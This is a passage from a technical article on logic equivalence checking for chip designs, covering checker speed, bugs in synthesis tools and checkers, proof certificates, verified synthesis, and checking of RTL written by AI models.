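Recent experiments show the same pattern on faster machines. Chen and colleagues ran ABC, the free checker from Berkeley, on two related arithmetic circuits. ABC took 11 seconds on a miter of 2,116 gates but had not finished one of 2,647 gates after an hour. Their own program, HybridCEC, took less than a tenth of a second on each. HybridCEC's times did not follow size closely either. The program needed 43 seconds for a miter of 10,182 gates and 445 seconds for a smaller one of 7,061.

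The multipliers in *ReVEAL* allow an even more direct comparison because they all multiply 128-bit numbers. Among 24 that had gone through the same optimization script, the slowest check took about 1,400 times as long as the fastest. Two of the multipliers differed only in the design of the final adder, and one took 400 times as long to check as the other.

A company can shorten an engineer's wait by using more processors. Chen and colleagues' parallel program was 77 times as fast on 64 threads as HybridCEC was on one, by a score that counts each unsolved circuit as taking twice the time limit. The extra processors do little to reduce the total machine time.

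A company that wants a second program to confirm the checker's proofs has to pay for that as well. The AI-written SAT solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* produce a record of each proof, which a small, formally verified program can then check. The researchers timed two of these solvers against ABC on open-source chip designs, with and without this extra step:

| Circuits | Speed relative to ABC, proofs unchecked | Speed relative to ABC, proofs checked |
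|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, 292 pairs used in developing the solver | 1.64 | 1.15 |
| OpenTitan, 8 new pairs | 3.47 | 2.17 |
| OpenROAD, 72 pairs used in developing the solver | 2.16 | 0.61 |
| OpenROAD, 32 new pairs | 2.81 | 1.21 |

Checking the proofs made the total time 1.4 to 3.5 times as long. In one of the four tests, a solver that was twice as fast as ABC without checking became slower than ABC with it. ABC had an easier task, because its own answers were never checked. But the first solver could not handle another eight new OpenTitan pairs, all of which ABC finished. Across all the kinds of problem in the study, developing a solver cost $37 on average and took about an hour and a half.

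These experiments were run on small circuits or single blocks. They do not show how long a commercial checker takes on a complete modern chip, where setup and the few hardest blocks may well determine the schedule.

### The simulation it replaced

Without an equivalence check, a team has to simulate the netlist on test inputs. According to a history of IBM's tools by Darringer and colleagues, in the late 1990s IBM's simulator ran a model of a single million-transistor processor at 350 clock cycles per second on one workstation. A model of a system with eight much larger processors ran at 10 cycles per second. At that rate, a billion cycles would take over three years. IBM could simulate a billion cycles in a weekend, but only by spreading the tests over a large number of workstations.

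Those speeds are for models built from the RTL that ignored what happens within a clock cycle. Simulating individual gates with their delays is slower still. A team that relied on gate-level simulation would have to rerun at least some of its tests at this slower speed, and again after each significant change to the netlist. If the gates are proved equivalent to the RTL, the results of the RTL tests also apply to them. IBM could therefore stop verifying function at the gate level once it had SAS, its equivalence checker.

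Siemens advertises on its page *FormalPro* that its equivalence checker of that name takes hours or even minutes to check designs that take days or weeks to simulate. Siemens has a commercial interest in the comparison, and an equivalence check can also run for days, as Golson found. But unlike simulation, which covers only a sample of the allowed inputs, a completed check covers all of them.

### What gate-level simulation can still find

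Darringer and colleagues limit their claim to the function of large synchronous designs, in which all registers follow strict clocking rules. IBM checked timing separately. An equivalence check compares the values the logic settles on, but a real gate takes time to react, and its output can briefly be wrong.

The selector built from four NAND gates shows how this happens. Suppose a and b are both 1, so the output y should be 1 whatever s is. Each gate takes one unit of time to respond, and s changes from 1 to 0 at time 0:

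```
time    s   n1  n2  n3  y
  0     0   0   0   1   1
  1     0   1   1   1   1
  2     0   1   1   0   0
  3     0   1   1   0   1
```

Gate g2 switches off its half of the selector at time 1, but g3 does not switch on the other half until time 2, because g1 must invert s first. The output y drops to 0 at time 2 and returns to 1 one unit later. An equivalence checker correctly passes this netlist because y settles at 1.

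The pulse is harmless if y feeds an ordinary register that reads its input only after the logic has settled. If y is a clock or reset wire, the pulse may make registers store or lose a value. A gate-level simulation with realistic delays can reveal the pulse if a test switches s while a and b are both 1.

Timing analysis, done by a separate program that adds up the delays along each path, finds most slow paths without simulation. However, engineers can set the program to ignore a path, or to allow a path two clock ticks instead of one. If such a setting is wrong, neither the timing analysis nor the equivalence check will normally detect the error. Signals that pass between parts of a chip with unrelated clocks cause similar problems.

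Teams also simulate the netlist to check that the chip starts up properly from unknown register values, and to test the scan chains that other programs added after synthesis. They may also simulate any block whose equivalence check did not finish. These runs are usually much shorter than a full functional test suite. Gate-level simulation is now used mainly for a few jobs that a combinational check does not cover.

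### How much faster the whole project becomes

A faster step helps a project only in proportion to the time that step used to take. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made this point about parallel computers in 1967, and it is now known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, then

```
overall speedup = 1 / ((1 - p) + p/k)
```

Here is an invented example. A team spends 30% of its effort designing gates by hand, 20% simulating them and 50% on everything else, such as writing and testing the RTL. Logic synthesis makes the gate design ten times faster, so the 30 units of effort become 3. An equivalence check that costs 2 units can replace the simulation:

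| Method | Designing gates | Checking gates | Everything else | Total | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand design and simulation | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Synthesis and simulation | 3 | 20 | 50 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Synthesis and equivalence checking | 3 | 2 | 50 | 55 | 1.82 |
| Both steps free | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2 |

Synthesis alone makes the project 1.37 times as fast. Improving the synthesis tool further would achieve very little, because even instant synthesis would raise the speedup only to 1.43. Replacing the simulation as well raises the speedup to 1.82. Improving these two steps can't raise it above 2, because other steps account for half of the original effort.

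The result also depends on how well the check works. If the team still has to do a quarter of the old simulation, the total rises to 60 units and the speedup falls to 1.67. If no simulation remains but the check takes 10 units instead of 2 because of difficult setup and unfinished comparisons, the speedup is 1.59.

The percentages are made up, but the example fits the order in which most companies adopted the tools. They adopted synthesis first, while they still simulated the gates, and equivalence checkers about ten years later, when simulation took up more of the effort.

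### The 2026 industry survey

Half of a real project's time may well go to work that synthesis and equivalence checking don't speed up. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), carried out with Wilson Research Group, surveyed 604 people, 320 of whom worked on ICs or application-specific chips and 284 on FPGAs, chips whose logic a customer can configure after manufacture. Verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. By Amdahl's law, a team that leaves its verification unchanged can at best finish in half the time, however fast it does everything else.

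First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. Harry Foster of Siemens reports in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of the IC and ASIC group achieved it, compared with 14.4% in 2024. If everyone in the group answered, 5% is 16 people.

The figures cover functional verification as a whole and do not isolate equivalence checks, either as a share of project time or as a cause of failed chips. This drop therefore does not show that equivalence checking has become less reliable. Foster lists logic and functional errors as a major reason for making a new version, along with problems in firmware, security, power, clocking and timing. If a functional error is already in the RTL, an equivalence check will pass gates that contain the same error. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) adds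 that a product can fail because of interactions between its parts even when every block is correct.

The comparison with 2024 also has weaknesses. According to *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024 and used the same general method in 2026, so neither survey is exactly comparable with those from 2007 to 2022. Many people left certain questions blank in 2024, while no question in 2026 had more than about 10% of answers missing. More of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are probably harder to get right than the average chip, so part of the drop may reflect who took the survey. Siemens also sells verification tools and benefits if customers believe verification is getting harder, though it warns readers not to treat any single factor as the cause.

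The 2026 survey was the first in the series to provide industry data on AI in verification. *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants used AI beyond trials or pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their work. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimization methods as AI, so the first figure may include participants who did not use language models. The main uses were finding the causes of failures, writing tests and analyzing how much of a design the tests covered. The most commonly named benefits were higher productivity and faster debugging. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data and trusting or explaining the results, rather than cost.

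## Bugs in synthesis tools and in the checkers themselves

A team that gives up most gate-level simulation relies on its equivalence checker to catch every mistake the synthesis tool makes. But the checker is a large program that also has bugs, as the designers in Hogan's account suspected. A wrong netlist can pass if both tools fail on the same logic. How often this happens depends on how reliable each tool is and whether their mistakes tend to coincide.

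### Random Verilog and wrong netlists

Herklotz and Wickerson (2020), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, tested synthesis tools with Verismith, a program that generates random Verilog. Verismith runs each module through a synthesis tool, then uses an equivalence checker to compare the netlist with the source. It avoids code whose result the language leaves open, such as a division by zero or a wire with two drivers. Every module therefore has one correct behavior, and a mismatch means some tool has a bug. When Verismith finds a mismatch, it cuts the module down, usually by half at a time, and keeps each cut only if the mismatch remains. In one trial, half of the wrong-netlist cases were reduced to 11 lines or fewer.

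The researchers used 18,000 hours of processor time to test five FPGA tools and reported 11 bugs. Seven produced wrong netlists (four in Yosys, three in Xilinx's Vivado), three caused crashes, and one was in Icarus Verilog, the simulator they used to confirm mismatches. The developers confirmed all 11.

One of the Vivado bugs needs only a single comparison, in which w1 is a signed two-bit number:

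```
if ({-1'b1 == w1}) r1 <= 1'b1;
```

"1'b1" means a one-bit 1. Since w1 has two bits, the tool has to widen the 1 to two bits before negating it. The correct widening is 01, whose negative is 11, or −1 as a signed number. Vivado widened it to 11, whose negative is 01, or +1. The register should therefore respond when w1 is −1, but in Vivado's netlist it responds when w1 is +1.

A bug in Yosys was harder to trigger. The source shifted a 1 to the right by w × 6 places, where w has three bits. Verilog keeps only the lowest three bits of that product, but Yosys kept all six. The mistake changes the output only when w is 4. The product is then 24, or 011000 in binary, and its lowest three bits are 0, so the 1 should stay where it is. The netlist instead shifted it by 24 places and output 0.

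The tools varied widely in how often they failed:

| Tool | Random modules | Wrong netlists |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 27.1% |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 2.3% |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 2.4% |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 1.1% |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0% |

These percentages don't measure how often a designer should expect a wrong netlist, because one bug can cause failures in thousands of random modules, and random code combines operators in ways that engineers rarely do. Upgrading the tool doesn't reliably help. When Herklotz and Wickerson ran the same modules through four versions of Vivado, the 2017.4 release fixed one group of failures and introduced two others, and 15 modules failed in every version.

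Later researchers have kept finding bugs. In *SynFuzz*, Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues (2025) simulated RTL and netlists side by side on the same random inputs. They found seven new synthesis bugs in three processors and a cryptographic circuit, so real designs can trigger these bugs too, not just artificial code. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) reports 18 bugs from three months of testing in 2024 on the then-latest versions of Vivado, Yosys, Quartus and Icarus Verilog. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) lists at least four new cases in which Vivado built the wrong logic. One involved selecting bits from a signal, as did an earlier Vivado bug that Verismith found.

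Some of the reported bugs are less serious because they don't produce a wrong netlist. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025), for example, describes mostly crashes in Vivado, which waste time. Most of this testing has been on FPGA tools, so it is weak evidence about the tools companies use for chips with fixed logic.

### False passes in three commercial checkers

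Checkers are harder to test in this way. To know the right answer for a random pair of designs, the tester would need another checker, which might have bugs too. Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues avoided this problem in *Who checks the checkers?* (2024) for checkers that compare RTL with a program in C or SystemC. Their tool, Equifuzz, writes small SystemC programs that take no input, so each program has one constant result. Equifuzz compiles each program and runs it once to get that result. It then writes a Verilog module that outputs the same constant, and gives the program and the module to the checker, which should report a pass.

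This method finds false alarms, in which the checker reports a difference between two designs that agree. The researchers wanted to find false passes, which are more dangerous. When a checker reports a difference, it also gives the value it computed for the SystemC program. In a false alarm, this value is wrong. The researchers put the wrong value into the Verilog module and ran the checker again. If the module passed, the checker had "proved" that the program produces the wrong value.

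Here is one of their cases, slightly shortened:

```
sc_int<1> x0 = -1;                     // one signed bit
sc_fixed<16,8> x1 = x0.range(0, 0);    // that bit as a 16-bit number
```

A signed one-bit number stores −1 as the bit 1. The second line selects this bit and treats it as unsigned, so the result is +1. With eight bits before the binary point and eight after it, +1 is 0100 in hexadecimal. The checker treated the bit as signed and computed −1, or FF00. It therefore rejected a Verilog module that correctly output 0100 and accepted one that output FF00.

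Over nine months, Equifuzz found 16 bugs in three major commercial checkers, whose names the researchers withheld because of license terms. Nine were false passes. Three of these involved invalid SystemC programs that the checker should have rejected, and the other six involved valid programs. Most of the remaining bugs were error messages for valid programs. Two of the vendors confirmed all 12 bugs in their checkers, including seven false passes. The third had not confirmed its four by publication. Donaldson writes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) that the vendors have since confirmed and fixed the bugs.

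Equifuzz built each of these programs in 30 random steps, such as a conversion or a multiplication. Every bug needed a combination of only two or three steps. Pardalos and colleagues point out that a vendor's handwritten tests can cover every language feature separately, but not every combination. In 24 hours on one checker, Equifuzz triggered 789 false alarms, many of them repeats, while two general-purpose generators of random C programs triggered at most 13 each.

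Equifuzz's test programs have no inputs, so they hardly exercise the part of a checker that searches for counterexamples or proves that none exist. In the published examples, the checkers misinterpreted SystemC by getting a sign wrong, taking the wrong bits of a number or accepting an illegal expression. The results therefore reveal little about SAT solving and sweeping, or about checkers that compare RTL with gates.

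### How a false pass could reach a chip

Donaldson, who helped to develop Equifuzz, is "not fully sold" on how dangerous bugs in verification tools are. The signed-bit example gives this doubt some support, because the checker accepts faulty RTL there only if the RTL outputs FF00, the same wrong value that the checker computes.

But RTL can come to match the checker's wrong value without coincidence. Pardalos and colleagues note that users usually blame their own code for an unexpected result. Suppose the RTL correctly outputs 0100 and the checker fails it, giving FF00 as the reference value. An engineer who trusts the checker may change the RTL until it passes. The researchers deliberately produced their false passes in the same way.

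A synthesizer and a checker can also have the same bug because their programmers misunderstood the same rules. Vivado's faulty comparison and the checker's misread bit were both sign errors. The 17 failures that Verismith found in Quartus Prime Lite, the free version of Intel's synthesis tool, were also sign errors, and all of them came from a Verilog function that makes a number signed. The rules of Verilog and SystemC for widening signed numbers are easy to get wrong, and programmers of checkers and synthesizers have to learn them from the same standards.

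### Independent errors and shared ones

A bad netlist passes if two things happen: the synthesis tool makes an error, and the checker misses it.

```
P(bad netlist passes) = P(synthesis errs) × P(checker misses the error)
```

Suppose, using invented figures, that synthesis errs on 1 design in 100 and the checker misses 1 error in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a bad netlist passes once in 100,000 designs. Now suppose that both tools use the same code to read Verilog, and that bugs in that code make the checker miss one in ten of the synthesizer's errors. A bad netlist then passes about once in 1,000 designs, 100 times as often.

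The table below extends the example to other amounts of sharing and to a better checker. Each entry is the number of designs per bad netlist that passes the checker.

| Errors hidden by shared parts | Checker misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Checker misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 91,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,100 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

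If the synthesis tool and the checker share no components, a checker that misses a tenth as many errors lets through a tenth as many bad netlists. But if shared components make the checker miss one error in ten, the same improvement to the rest of the checker makes almost no difference, because those errors still get through.

Verismith had a shared part of this kind, because Yosys prepared both designs for the equivalence check even when it was also the synthesis tool under test. If Yosys misread a line of Verilog in the same way both times, the comparison would pass. Herklotz and Wickerson still found wrong netlists from Yosys because some bugs were in optimizations that it applies only during full synthesis. They also suggested comparing Yosys's netlist with one from another synthesis tool, so that Yosys has to read only two netlists, which are much simpler than the original source.

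Tools that share no code can still depend on the same files. If a cell library wrongly describes a NAND gate as a NOR gate, the synthesizer will use the cell in the wrong places, and a checker that reads the same description will not detect the error. Golson suggested that the "paranoid" could guard against this by first checking the synthesis library against the cell models used in simulation.

### One vendor for both tools

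Synopsys sells both Design Compiler, a synthesis tool, and Formality, an equivalence checker, and users have long argued about whether this is safe. In 2002 Golson dismissed the claim that the two share code as an "old canard". He wrote that it might once have been true, but that different people now developed the critical parts of each tool separately. He was glad that the tools shared some less important code, such as the code for displaying circuit diagrams and reading the same library files. Golson was a user of the tools and gave no evidence about how Synopsys organized its work, so his claim that the work was separate is hard to assess from outside.

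Five years later, an anonymous engineer signing as The Artful Dodger raised "fox-guarding-the-chickens concerns" in the same DeepChip discussion as The Silver Surfer. The engineer was worried about the encrypted files that described DesignWare, Synopsys's ready-made blocks. Design Compiler and Formality both used these files, but other companies' checkers could not read them. If a file was wrong, both Synopsys tools might accept the error.

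The discussion began after 40 flip-flops disappeared from a user's netlist. Cadence's Conformal reported a mismatch, so the user turned off an option that lets Design Compiler carry constant values through registers. The new netlist passed, and the user concluded that the option had a bug. They also advised against hint files, in which a synthesis tool records its changes for the checker, because the checker might accept a wrong assumption from the tool it is supposed to check.

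The Artful Dodger suggested an explanation that does not involve a synthesis error. A synthesizer may remove a register whose value never changes, and a checker has to establish that the removal was allowed. The two tools often find different sets of constant registers, and the check then fails even if every removal was correct. The passing netlist is not evidence either way, since it would have passed whether the removals were right or wrong. The Artful Dodger described a setting that makes Conformal search for constants among the unmatched registers, but the discussion does not record whether anyone tried it on the 40 flip-flops.

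The Silver Surfer tested the claim about hint files by deleting a register from a netlist and editing the hint file to mark the register as constant. Formality rejected the false hint, reported the rejection, and failed the netlist.

A checker can use hints safely if it proves each one. Take a register that starts at 0:

```
always @(posedge clk) q <= q & a;
```

A hint might state that q is always 0. The proof has two steps. First, q starts at 0. Second, if q is 0 at one tick, its value at the next tick, "q & a", is also 0. If the designer had written "q | a" instead, the second step would fail when a is 1, and the checker would have to discard the hint. Because the checker proves a hint before using it, the hint can guide its search without having to be trusted.

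Constraints are different. The earlier constraint that s is always 1 describes the circuits around the selector, so the checker cannot prove it from the selector alone. If it is wrong, the synthesizer and the checker will make the same mistake. The Silver Surfer also tried only one kind of false hint on one checker. Conformal could not use the hint files because Synopsys encrypted them.

### A second vendor's checker

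Using another company's checker removes most shared code, which might move a team from the bottom row of the table above to a higher one. But that checker still depends on the same constraints, cell library and language standard, and its developers may misunderstand the same rule.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example from solvers, the programs that do the proving inside many verification tools. Boolector and Bitwuzla both mishandled formulas that define several names at once, and both could report that such a formula had no solution when it had one. An engineer who used one to confirm the other's answer would have seen them agree. Bitwuzla grew out of Boolector, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated programs. Philipp also notes that tools written by separate runs of the same AI model can contain the same mistakes, even if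 neither run saw the other's work.

### Proofs that a small program can replay

An engineer can also check a solver's result without running a second tool. When a solver reports that no counterexample exists, there is nothing to simulate. Many SAT solvers can therefore write a certificate, a list of small steps that lead from the clauses to a contradiction. A much simpler program then replays the steps to check them.

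The selector is small enough for a complete certificate. Here are its 17 clauses again, numbered so that the certificate can refer to them:

```
 1  not s or not a or r         10  b or n3
 2  not s or a or not r         11  n1 or n3
 3  s or not b or r             12  not b or not n1 or not n3
 4  s or b or not r             13  n2 or y
 5  s or n1                     14  n3 or y
 6  not s or not n1             15  not n2 or not n3 or not y
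 7  a or n2                     16  r or y
 8  s or n2                     17  not r or not y
 9  not a or not s or not n2
```

The certificate adds four more lines, each with the numbers of the clauses that justify it:

```
18  not s or not a      1, 9, 13, 17
19  not s               18, 2, 6, 7, 11, 15, 16
20  not b               19, 3, 5, 12, 14, 17
21  (empty)             19, 20, 4, 8, 10, 15, 16
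```

To check line 18, the program assumes the opposite, that s and a are both 1. Clause 1 then forces r to be 1, clause 9 forces n2 to be 0, and clause 13 forces y to be 1, which makes clause 17 false. Line 18 must therefore be true, and the program can use it to check later lines. Line 21 is a clause with no conditions, which no values can make true. If it follows from the other clauses, they cannot all be true together, so there is no counterexample.

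A proof in the LRAT format includes numbers that identify which clause to use next, so the checking program never has to search. Philipp explains that this format keeps the program small enough to be verified in turn. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the numbers, so the program has to find the clauses itself.

The same certificate does not work for the faulty netlist in which an engineer connected g3 to b instead of n1. Clause 11 then becomes "b or n3". At line 19, the first four clauses still make a, r and n1 equal to 0 and n2 equal to 1, but clause 11 no longer determines n3, so the program cannot continue and rejects the certificate.

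Even these small programs have had serious bugs. Philipp found that lrat-check, which comes with the widely used proof checker drat-trim, could accept line 21 without justification, so a certificate with only that line could "prove" the faulty netlist correct. Drat-trim itself read the number −010 as −8 because it treated numbers with a leading zero as base eight. Philipp had AI agents write new checkers and prove them correct with separate proof software, and these checkers rejected every bad certificate. An engineer who uses them still has to trust the proof software, the compilers and some of the code that reads files.

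A certificate also covers only the clauses, not the translation of the designs into clauses. Philipp describes a solver called Sundance that ignored commands to drop part of a problem and then produced a valid proof for a different problem from the one in its input. The same could happen with the misread SystemC bit. The checker would translate it into clauses for −1, and the solver could correctly prove that −1 equals FF00, so a certificate would not have exposed the false pass.

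By 2018, engineers at the processor company Centaur Technology were using Swords's sweeping program every day, but its correctness proof assumed that the SAT solver had no bugs. Replaying the solver's certificates would remove the need for that assumption. One of the solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* combines sweeping with a proof log and returns "unknown" when it cannot finish a proof.

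Certificates are rarer when registers have moved. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, know of no other dedicated equivalence checker that produces them. Common checkers first move registers themselves to make the two designs line up, so they use an unverified form of the same operation they are supposed to check. Seufert and Scholl's program instead outputs a statement about the registers that anyone can verify. For the two adders in the earlier section, this statement could be "ra + rb = rs". A separate program has to confirm three facts:

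1. The statement is true when the chip starts.
2. Whenever it is true, the outputs agree.
3. If it is true at one tick, it is true at the next.

Each of these involves at most one clock tick, so a SAT solver can prove them without following the chip's behavior over time. On a selection of open circuit designs, the new program did far better than the best general-purpose program that produces certificates, and was competitive with ABC's checker, which does not produce certificates.

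### Synthesis tools proved correct

Another approach is to prove the synthesis tool correct once, for every design it accepts. Lööw (2021) presents Lutsig, a Verilog synthesis tool with such a proof. The theorem guarantees that any netlist Lutsig produces does only what the Verilog source allows. If Lutsig cannot guarantee this for a design, it stops with an error.

Verilog's two readings, one for simulation and one for synthesis, made this harder. Lööw (2022), in *Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development*, discusses a block like this, which is supposed to describe logic without memory:

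```
always_comb begin
  y   = tmp | c;
  tmp = a & b;
end
```

In simulation, the first line uses the old value of tmp, which the circuit would need memory to store. A synthesizer may ignore the order of the lines and build "(a & b) | c". According to Lööw, when the two readings disagree, some commercial tools build the wrong circuit without a warning, some give a warning and some stop, and even a single tool may do all three. Lööw proved that Lutsig always stops if the readings of such a block differ.

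An engineer using Lutsig relies on Lööw's mathematical description of Verilog and on the proof software that checked the theorem. Lutsig accepts only a small part of Verilog and targets only FPGAs. An unverified program reads the Verilog text file if the engineer supplies one, and other unverified tools place the finished netlist on the chip. Lutsig also uses a form of equivalence checking for the step that maps logic onto an FPGA's building blocks, where it checks the result of each run instead of relying on a general proof.

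Engineers must still check that they have proved the right property. Lööw's example is a filter that averages the last four readings of an eight-bit signal. Lööw proved that the Verilog meets a precise specification, and Lutsig's theorem extends this result to the netlist. But the specification uses eight-bit arithmetic, in which sums wrap around at 256. Four readings of 100 add up to 400, which wraps to 144, so the filter gives their average as 36 instead of 100.

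## Checking chip designs written by AI

A designer can make the mistake in Lööw's filter with one line of Verilog, in which r0 to r3 and avg are all eight bits wide:

```
assign avg = (r0 + r1 + r2 + r3) >> 2;
```

The ">> 2" shifts the sum two places to the right, which divides it by four. Verilog does the addition in eight bits because no signal in the line is wider, so a large sum wraps around before the division. The synthesis tool builds the circuit as written and the equivalence check passes, but the chip computes the average of four readings of 100 as 36.

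The person who wrote the RTL usually knows what the filter is for and may notice that 36 is absurd. But a language model can now write the line in seconds from the request "average the last four readings". The equivalence check then compares two machine-made descriptions. It still catches the synthesis tool's errors, but nobody has yet established that the RTL it uses as a reference is right. If the same model also writes the tests, it may pick readings of 10, 20, 30 and 40, whose sum fits in eight bits. Those tests would miss the overflow in the RTL, much as a checker can miss a synthesizer's error when both contain the same mistake.

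Most participants in Siemens's 2026 survey already used AI in verification, so this is a practical concern. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that a tool's acceptance does not by itself prove a design correct, because assertions, tests and proofs can all pass without capturing everything the designer intended. How strongly a pass supports correctness depends on where the reference came from.

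### Rewriting a circuit that already works

If AI rewrites an existing circuit, the old version can serve as the reference, and the equivalence check works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the new one.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a system in which language models propose programs, automatic evaluators score them, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. The system proposed a change to the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. Engineers had already optimized this circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found bits that the circuit did not need. Google included the change in an upcoming TPU.

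Suppose a circuit stores the sum of two four-bit numbers in six bits. The largest possible sum is 30, which fits in five bits, so the sixth bit is always 0 and an equivalence checker will accept a version without it. If neither number ever exceeds 7 on the real chip, the fifth bit is unnecessary too. But the checker will accept its removal only if an engineer supplies that limit as a constraint, and the constraint could be wrong.

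Google DeepMind writes that the proposal had to pass "robust verification methods" but doesn't name them. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* adds only that TPU designers validated the change. Both versions are RTL for the same function, so an equivalence check would be the obvious choice, but neither account mentions one.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system has since become a regular tool for optimizing TPU designs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes one of its circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of chips. Engineers can't judge a counterintuitive circuit by whether it looks right, so they depend more on their check. Google again does not name the check it used.

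Researchers have published much more detail about recovering readable RTL from netlists, where the netlist is the reference and a language model writes the new version. In the method of Efe and colleagues, an AI agent rewrites a cone of logic, and a checker either proves the rewrite equivalent or returns a counterexample. If the rewrite fails, the agent can try twice more. If every attempt fails, the original gates stay in place, so a wrong answer can make the result harder to read but not incorrect. Other agents combine the pieces, and the checker compares every new version with the one before it and the final RTL with the original netlist.

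The proofs for individual cones also helped the models succeed. Claude Haiku 5.5 recovered four of five designs with the full method, but only two when the researchers gave it the cones without checking each rewrite. The researchers also rechecked 152 successful results with different proof programs, which confirmed 147 and ran out of time on the other five.

Even this arrangement depends on knowing what each cell in the reference does. In one experiment, Efe and colleagues hid the function of each cell type in a circuit of 43 gates. After random simulation ruled out some possibilities, 379 ways of assigning functions to the cell types remained. A model could write compact RTL for a wrong assignment, and the checker would still prove it equivalent to the reference because the checker used the same assignment.

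*RTLREX* reports equivalent RTL for all 30 circuits in a 2022 contest. The circuits contained arithmetic but no registers. For one circuit, the language model's first attempts failed the equivalence check, so it requested tests at particular values. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, while a sum of 512 contributed −512. The model inferred that the circuit treated the sum as a signed ten-bit number, and its corrected RTL passed.

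The same paper describes a flaw in an earlier recovery tool, WolFEx, which reported two circuits as equivalent if its checker ran out of time without finding a counterexample. An engineer would treat the timeout as inconclusive, but an automatic system that reads only the final answer would accept the circuit.

### Recording what a design does now

An equivalence check is too strict when an edit is supposed to change some of a design's behavior. If an engineer asks an AI agent to add a feature, the new design should fail a comparison with the old one. But the engineer still wants to know whether the agent broke any existing behavior that was supposed to stay the same.

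Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026) address this in *Will AI mess my RTL?* with a tool called SVApshot. A language model reads the existing RTL and writes assertions, which are precise statements about how its signals behave. A formal tool then tries to prove each assertion. If one fails, the language model gets up to five attempts to correct it. The proven assertions form a snapshot of the design's current behavior. After a later edit, the formal tool tries to prove them again, and any failure points to a change in that behavior.

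The researchers tried this on a 115-line arbiter, which decides whether a processor's instruction side or data side may look up a memory address next. They asked a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to reorganize the code without changing the module's interface. In the original, if the arbiter was idle and only the data side had a request, the request went straight through. The agent split the logic into two blocks but attached this behavior to the wrong state, and one of the assertions failed.

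An ordinary equivalence check would presumably have found this bug as well, since the agent was only supposed to reorganize the code. It would also have compared everything the arbiter does, whereas a snapshot covers only what its assertions describe. With GPT-4.1 mini writing the assertions, coverage ranged from 39% for a memory address buffer to 100% for an arithmetic unit. Coverage could also vary widely between models. On one multiplier, GPT-4.1 mini's assertions covered 98.9% of the design, while Llama 3.3 70B's covered 1.8%. Both models are now old, and a snapshot cost only about €0.50 on average, so better coverage is probably affordable.

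A bigger weakness is that SVApshot assumes the starting RTL is correct, which Homs and colleagues list as a limitation. For the filter, a language model might write an assertion that if all four readings are equal, the average equals them too. The formal tool would find a counterexample at 64, because four times 64 is 256, which wraps to 0. The assertion has exposed a real bug, but SVApshot treats the assertion as wrong, so the model might limit it to readings below 64, and the corrected version would pass. If another assertion records the wrapped sum exactly, the snapshot will report a failure when somebody later fixes the filter.

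### A C program as the reference

The filter's mistake would be much easier to catch if the team also had a C program. C normally converts eight-bit numbers to a wider type before adding them, so this line gives the right average:

```
avg = (r0 + r1 + r2 + r3) / 4;
```

A checker that compares C with RTL would find readings on which they disagree, such as four readings of 100. The team can also run the C program on real data long before the chip exists, which gives people a chance to notice mistakes in the reference itself.

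Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, built a system that generates RTL around such a check. It works in four steps:

1. A compiler divides the C program into functions and works out which functions depend on which.
2. A language model writes a Verilog module for each function, starting with those that do not depend on any others.
3. An academic checker, hw-cbmc, compares each module with its C function.
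4. If the two differ, a program reduces the counterexample to the signals that disagree, and a language model uses it to correct the module. The system allows up to 20 corrections.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to generate arithmetic modules for two number formats, 16-bit floating point and HiFloat8, an eight-bit format from Huawei's AI chips. They did 20 runs for each module. Depending on the module, 5% to 95% of first attempts passed the check, and 70% to 100% of runs succeeded after corrections. A HiFloat8 adder that took several clock cycles had the lowest final success rate.

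On one module, the full system succeeded in 95% of runs. The rate fell to 55% when the researchers stopped using counterexamples to guide the corrections.

Dividing the program into functions also helped. The complete 16-bit floating-point adder takes about 1,130 lines of RTL. When the researchers gave the models the entire adder as one task, with a limit of 30 corrections, no run succeeded. When they divided it, the top module passed in every run, but those runs started with parts that the checker had already proved correct. Two of those parts had success rates of 85% and 95%, so if the failures are independent, an attempt to build the whole adder this way would succeed at most about 81% of the time.

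The proved circuits were larger and slower than versions optimized by engineers:

| Circuit | Area, FormalRTL | Area, engineer | Delay, FormalRTL | Delay, engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFloat8 multiplier | 1,015 µm² | 743 µm² | 3.29 ns | 1.78 ns |
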